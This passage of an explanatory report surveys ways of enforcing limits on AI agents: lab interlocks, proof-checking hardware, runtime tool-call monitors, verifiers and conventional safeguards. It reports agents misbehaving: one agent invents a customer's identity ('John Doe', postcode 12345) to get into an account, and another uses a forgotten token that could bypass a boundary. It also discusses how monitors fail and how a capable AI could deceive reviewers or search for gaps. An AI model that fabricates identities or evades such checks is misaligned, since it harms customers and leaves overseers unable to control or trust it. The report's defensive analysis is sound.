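The Duke filter and the sputtering machine's interlocks protect the equipment, but neither judges whether an experiment makes sense. Wang and colleagues left this out deliberately, because a narrow guarantee is easier to verify. At the sputtering machine, three errors passed every check:

| Error | Why the checks missed it | How people found it |
|---|---|---|
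| Layers 20% too thick | The recipe was valid, but the recorded carbon rate was wrong | X-ray measurement of the mirror |
| A full run with nothing in the holder | No sensor detects a missing sample | Thickness check the same day |
| Argon and nitrogen valves with swapped labels | The machine's own description was wrong | A researcher noticed before the first real run |

The thickness error began with a correct calculation. The carbon in each pair had to be 5.38 nanometres thick, and laboratory records gave a rate of 0.0403 nanometres a second:

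5.38 / 0.0403 ≈ 133 seconds

The real rate was about 0.053 nanometres per second, so 133 seconds produced about 7 nanometres of carbon. After receiving the X-ray results, the agent corrected its times. The next two mirrors were within 2.3% and 0.8% of the target, inside the 3% limit the researchers had set in advance. The team never ran the human-written recipe it had planned as a comparison, so the study cannot show whether a person would have done better.

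The failed mirrors wasted only materials and machine time, but similar errors can do more damage elsewhere. *Schema-Bound LLM Control of Scientific Instrumentation through Model Context Protocol Skills* (dos Reis and Dravid, 2026) presents range checks for electron microscopes that reject a request to tilt the sample by 95° when the limit is 80°. Dos Reis and Dravid call this "bounded execution" rather than safety because an exposure within the permitted range can still destroy a delicate sample. Their tests used only a simulated microscope.

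In chemistry, a permitted action could injure someone. In *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues (2026) let an agent at the University of Toronto choose the order in which an instrument measured 28 chemical mixtures that people had prepared. The software refused or deferred 12 of the agent's 465 tool calls. Eleven involved duplicate requests or a busy instrument, and one came before the researcher had switched the agent on. The software did not check whether an experiment was hazardous, and Liu and colleagues describe its checks as "operational rather than chemical". They suggest adding a chemical-safety agent, which would be useful but would still be a guardrail that relies on a model.

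Limits can also change without approval. About 20 minutes after approving a limit of 20 measurements, the Toronto researcher raised it to 30. The software had no way to amend an approved limit, so the change went into the project's record without passing through the approval step. This change was harmless, but a more important limit could have been removed the same way.

*Safe-SDL* (2026) points out that traditional laboratory safety rules assume that people are present to use their judgement and step in. At Toronto, the agent worked for almost eight and a half hours without a message from the researcher. A chemist working by hand might notice an unexpected smell or a flask getting hot, but an unattended system needs a sensor for each and a rule for how to respond.

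In biology, an experiment can also work as planned and produce something dangerous. Turner's *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (2026) discusses AutoDNA, a laboratory in Shanghai where agents turn plain-language requests into molecular biology experiments. The demonstrations do not show that a novice could do dangerous work there, because people built the laboratory and prepared its materials, and no cells or animals were used. But Turner warns that operational safety is not the same as biosecurity. Limits on volumes and temperatures cannot distinguish a harmful DNA sequence from a harmless one, because a machine can make both with the same steps.

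## Proposals for enforcing limits on AI: hardware, proofs and independent software

The limits in the earlier cases each suit one machine, bank or laboratory, but several authors have proposed designs that could apply to almost any AI system that acts. The most ambitious design is hardware that blocks any action without a mathematical proof that the action is safe. Engineers have also built fixed checks that sit between a model and its tools. Some authors would let models write control programs but not run anything themselves, and others would extend safety practices that other industries already use. The authors disagree mainly about how capable an attacker the limits must withstand and how much of the world a rule can describe.

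### Hardware that requires a proof

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, propose putting dangerous equipment under "provable contracts". A provable contract is secure hardware that allows an action only after checking that it complies with a formal specification, a rule written in precise mathematical language. Their examples include locks, drones and DNA synthesisers. People set the rule with AI's help. An AI may write the program that runs the equipment and the proof that the program obeys the rule, but it may not write the program that checks the proof.

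A drug dispenser makes a simpler example. Suppose a hospital wants it never to release more than 10 mg in any 24 hours.

1. Staff write the rule formally. If s is the total released in the past 24 hours, s must never exceed 10.
2. An AI writes a program for the dispenser. When somebody requests a positive amount r, the program releases r or 10 − s, whichever is smaller.
3. The AI also writes a proof that this program obeys the rule.
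4. A proof checker inside tamper-resistant hardware goes through the proof line by line.
5. If every line follows from the ones before it, the hardware lets the program run the dispenser's motor. Otherwise the motor stays off.

The proof is short. At the start s is 0, which is within the limit. If s is at most 10 before a release of d, then

d ≤ 10 − s, so s + d ≤ 10

and the total is still within the limit afterwards. Between releases s can only fall, as old doses drop out of the 24-hour window. The rule therefore holds after any sequence of requests. If the patient has had 7 mg and somebody requests 5, the program releases 3. Testing could only put an upper limit on the program's failure rate, whereas the proof covers every request.

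This rule is so simple that the hardware could compare s + d with 10 without needing a proof. A proof is more useful when an AI writes a long program, such as one that will run the dispenser for a month, and nobody can list every situation the program will meet.

The proposal relies on proofs being hard to find but easy to check. A proof is a string of symbols, and the number of possible strings grows exponentially with length, so finding the right one is hard. But a program that checks proofs in Metamath, a language for formal mathematics, takes only 300 lines of Python. People can inspect a program that short, so they do not have to trust the AI that found the proof.

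In 2023, AI could not yet write proofs on the scale that Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal needed. *VeruSAGE-Bench* (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 completed 94% of 849 proof tasks for systems software, at an average of about $14 and 15 minutes each. This part of the proposal now looks practical for ordinary software. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, argues that coding agents could make formal verification (proving that a program meets its specification) cheap enough for wide use, though it would not remove every risk.

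Tegmark and Omohundro argue that proof is the only path to controlling highly capable AI. If no proof exists that a computer system is safe, they reason, there must be some way to make it unsafe, and a capable AI may find it. This reasoning is sound for a system with a finite number of states, but a proof can exist without anyone having found it, so a system with no known proof may still be safe.

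### What a proof leaves out

The main objection is that a proof covers a model of the world, not the actual patient or plant. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) makes this argument at length. In the dispenser, the proof is about the number s. If the pharmacy loads a solution of twice the usual strength, the program records 10 mg while the patient receives 20 mg, and the proof is still valid. The proof also doesn't cover a dose that a nurse gives by hand, or a patient whose failing kidneys make 10 mg dangerous.

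Dickson gives the example of the Perseverance Mars lander. Its engineers used a formal verification tool to show that internal bugs would not make the onboard software fail, but they proved nothing about the landing. By one analysis he cites, even perfect software would leave about 80% of the failure risk of Mars missions. He adds that nobody can easily tell whether a physical machine matches the one in the proof, since it may have a manufacturing defect or a hidden backdoor. A proof would therefore have to come with continuous physical inspections.

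Omohundro has replied that engineers do not need to prove things about arbitrary systems, because they can design new ones to make a proof possible. His paper with Tegmark lists an open research problem, which is how to bound the error between a physical device and its mathematical model. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple and colleagues (2024) describe proofs as relative to a model of the world. They would accept a proven upper bound on the chance of failure where a full proof is impossible.

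For the dispenser, a bound on the error is easy to use. If the pump may deliver up to 5% more than the program commands, the hospital can set the program's limit at

10 / 1.05 ≈ 9.52 mg

and the patient gets no more than 10. But the 5% comes from measurement, so this part of the guarantee is only as good as the hospital's testing and maintenance.

In a comment published with Dickson's article, a reader objects that he attacks a broader claim than the proponents make. The reader says they want to prove only that a DNA synthesiser cannot make certain pathogens, which does not require predicting what any piece of DNA would do to a human body. This is fair to some of their examples, but Tegmark and Omohundro also write that AI would make only biochemical designs that are "provably safe for humans". The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* says such proofs are far beyond the state of the art.

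The narrow version of the proposal holds up much better against the objection. A proof can guarantee that a dispenser stays below a set limit, but someone still has to choose the right limit. *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) notes that formal verification often cannot handle properties that depend on meaning. Whether a company owes a payment is one such property.

### A fixed check on one tool call

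Engineers can enforce rules without special hardware by putting a fixed program between the model and its tools. In *Soteria*, He, Desai and colleagues (2026) built one and tested it on simulated customer service and office tasks. Suppose a customer asks an airline's AI agent to cancel a booking, and the airline allows this only if the customer has not flown any part of the trip. The model outputs a request to cancel booking RES123.

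Before the request reaches the airline's system, a monitor reads a log of every earlier tool call in the session, with its inputs and result. It then applies a rule:

for every cancellation, there must be an earlier flight check on the same booking with the result "not flown"

If the log contains a flight check for this booking, the cancellation goes ahead. If the agent skipped the check or ran it on another booking, the monitor blocks the call. The agent receives the reason for the refusal and the remaining steps of a plan that a program has usually already verified against the same rules. It can then run the flight check and try again, or tell the customer that the airline can't cancel.

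Another rule requires the refund amount to come from an earlier lookup of the booking, so the agent cannot make one up. No physical device could enforce either rule.

No agent broke a rule across 207 tasks and four models, but this is nearly automatic because the monitor blocks any call that would break one. The share of tasks completed is more informative. With Claude Opus 4.6, the agent completed 88% of the airline tasks without a violation, compared with 56% under the best alternative. On the office tasks it completed only 19%, compared with 12% under the best alternative. The planning also raised the average cost of an airline task from $0.32 with no safeguards to $0.80.

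Turning the airline's policy into 24 formal rules took a few hours, with a model drafting the rules and people checking them. An audit by He and colleagues of their own results still found wrong and missing rules, and the monitor enforces wrong rules as reliably as correct ones.

Translation from plain language into formal rules is a known weak point. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, cites a test in which GPT-4o translated descriptions of planning problems: 96.1% of the translations were in valid form, but only 24.8% had the right meaning. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and newer models probably do better, but these errors are easy to miss because the faulty translations look correct.

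Rules can also be too broad. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) cites a study in which generic rules fired on 29.3% of harmless runs. Staff who saw that many false alarms would probably soon switch the rules off.

An agent may also find a way around the check. *Containment Verification* (2026) describes a proven boundary for agents' actions, but its guarantee holds only if every outside effect passes through that boundary. An agent that finds a forgotten token, as PocketOS's did, may be able to bypass it. The proof also covers a model of the program rather than the running code, so Dickson's objection applies to software too.

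Some of the information that a check needs may not exist until later. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, give the example of a care robot with three rooms to visit. Before it sets off, software can compare its plan with rules such as rest hours. Only current information from the building can show that Room 15 is off limits because of a clinical procedure, and only the motion controller can keep the robot's movements safe from moment to moment. Bensalem and colleagues therefore want three separate checks. If each one's guarantee holds 99% of the time, the chance that all three hold is at least

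1 − (0.01 + 0.01 + 0.01) = 0.97

even if their failures are related. In a refinery, the protective layers back each other up, so adding one makes accidents rarer. The robot's checks cover different dangers, and a failure of any one leaves its danger uncovered. An agent that only makes payments could manage without the check on movement.

### Blocked steps and unfinished tasks

Blocking an agent's bad actions does not ensure that it then completes the task safely. Dantas and colleagues consider this the most significant finding on enforcement in their survey, but it rests on one study, and they rate the certainty of the evidence "Very Low".

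*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested two fairly small models in 2,970 simulated airline and shop conversations. In some set-ups, a verifier screened each action before it took effect. In one shop setting, it caught 94.1% of the proposed actions that broke the rules. Yet agents in that setting completed fewer than 1% of tasks correctly and without a violation, and the best figure in any setting was 5.3%.

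Part of the gap is arithmetic, because a single missed violation makes the whole conversation unsafe. If a conversation contained ten forbidden proposals, the chance of catching them all would be

0.941¹⁰ ≈ 0.54

The agents also failed to find a safe alternative after nearly 85% of interventions, and either repeated themselves or stalled. A common violation was making up a customer's details. In one run without the verifier, a simulated customer was reluctant to share identifying information, so the agent tried "John Doe" with the postcode 12345 and got into an account.

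The study is weak evidence against fixed checks. Its verifier was a model guardrail, the same language model in a different role. After three refusals in a row, the system let the last proposal through. Safe completion was also close to zero without a verifier, so the verifier did not cause the failures. Sah and colleagues themselves propose a fixed rule that would reject any identifier not found in an earlier tool result.

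Other systems do much better. Agent-C, which the survey also covers, replaces a forbidden call with a permitted one instead of only blocking it. With GPT-5, it raised compliance from 83.7% to 100% and task completion from 66.1% to 70.6%. Soteria's agents had a plan to return to after a refusal. Pairing a refusal with a safe alternative therefore seems wise, especially where doing nothing is also harmful, such as when a patient needs insulin or a heart drug.

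### Programs that models write and people approve

Soteria has to check every call because the model keeps making decisions. *A Soft Landing into the Singularity* (Rivelli, 2025) proposes taking those decisions away from the model. In what the paper calls mediated control, a language model writes a deterministic program, people review it and decide whether to use it, and an ordinary computer runs it. At a water plant, for example, a model could write the program that sets the dose of lye. Engineers would test it, and the plant's controller would run it with no connection to the model. The running program would not be vulnerable to prompt injection, and the same sequence of readings would always produce the same doses.

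Rivelli wants the code in small modules that people can test separately, with comments that explain the design. He also wants formal verification of the most critical parts where feasible, and monitoring while the program runs. He concedes that models can write faulty code, that people can find out what some deterministic programs will do only by running them, and that no framework can guarantee protection from a very capable AI that deceives its reviewers.

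Tegmark and Omohundro propose a similar design, in which they expect the programs that act to be verified code rather than neural networks. In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes a toy case in which a neural network learned to add, software converted the network into Python code, and his team proved the code correct for all numbers.

A deterministic program can still be dangerous, as the Therac-25's was. If models write thousands of programs, review could also become a bottleneck, and reviewers may tire of checking them, as Claude Code's users did. Some tasks also need a model at the moment of action. A fixed program can run a pump, but it would struggle to interview a patient about dizziness. Rivelli acknowledges a trade-off between predictability and the ability to handle complex, poorly defined problems.

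### Extending existing safety practice

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, argue that people can keep control of AI without a technical breakthrough. They see relying on a model's training and having a person approve every action as opposite extremes. Approving everything, they argue, either turns people into rubber stamps or loses out to a less safe competitor. Between these extremes they list methods from other fields, including:

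- fail-safes, which put a system into a safe state when it malfunctions
- circuit breakers, like those on stock exchanges
- least privilege, which gives an agent only the access its task requires
- reversible actions, which let people undo a mistake

A cumulative stop at Knight Capital and a narrower token at PocketOS would have been safeguards of this kind. Such safeguards cost far less than a new kind of proof-checking hardware because engineers already know how to build them.

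The essay's optimistic conclusion holds only if AI systems do not become meaningfully more capable than people who use AI. Tegmark and Omohundro assume that they will, and want limits that even a superintelligent attacker could not defeat. A collection of familiar safeguards would be too weak against such an attacker, which would search for the gaps between them. OpenAI's agent has already got through a flaw in the Medicare portal that the operator had missed. But many serious errors, such as a tenfold overdose or a duplicate payment, involve no attacker, and familiar safeguards work well against them.

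Narayanan and Kapoor also expect market forces to encourage good control, because error-prone AI makes little business sense, and want regulation where those forces fall short. Market pressure is weaker when somebody else bears the loss, as customers do under several US banks' new terms, so more regulation may be needed than they expect.

### Costs and failures of hardware and software limits

| | Hardware-level constraint | Independent software limit |
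|---|---|---|
| Who can change it? | Somebody at the machine | Anyone with the right account, possibly from far away |
| How do people correct a wrong limit? | A visit or new part for each machine | One update for all machines |
| What can it check? | Physical quantities such as pressure, current and dose | Sensor readings, names, prices, records and the order of actions |
| How does it usually fail? | Wear, a wrong part or a bypass left in place | Wrong settings, an unguarded route or stolen credentials |

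Suppose a hospital group has 500 dispensers and learns that their 10 mg limit is too high for some patients. If a physical part sets the limit and takes half an hour to replace, technicians would need 250 hours to replace it in every dispenser. A software update could correct all 500 in an evening, but a mistaken or malicious update could raise their limits just as quickly.

Tegmark and Omohundro propose a middle course, in which secure hardware also enforces a procedure, such as a vote, for changing the rules. No single person or agent could then loosen a limit, but an urgent correction would have to wait for the vote. They also recommend sensors that detect tampering and erase the device's cryptographic keys. They concede that an attacker could trigger this defence to disable the device, which in a hospital could be as harmful as an overdose.

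A hospital can avoid some of these problems by using hardware and software for different limits. The dose that would kill almost any adult rarely changes, so where frequent refilling is practical, the dispenser can have a reservoir too small to hold that much. The right limit for each patient depends on weight, age and illness, and software can adjust it from day to day.
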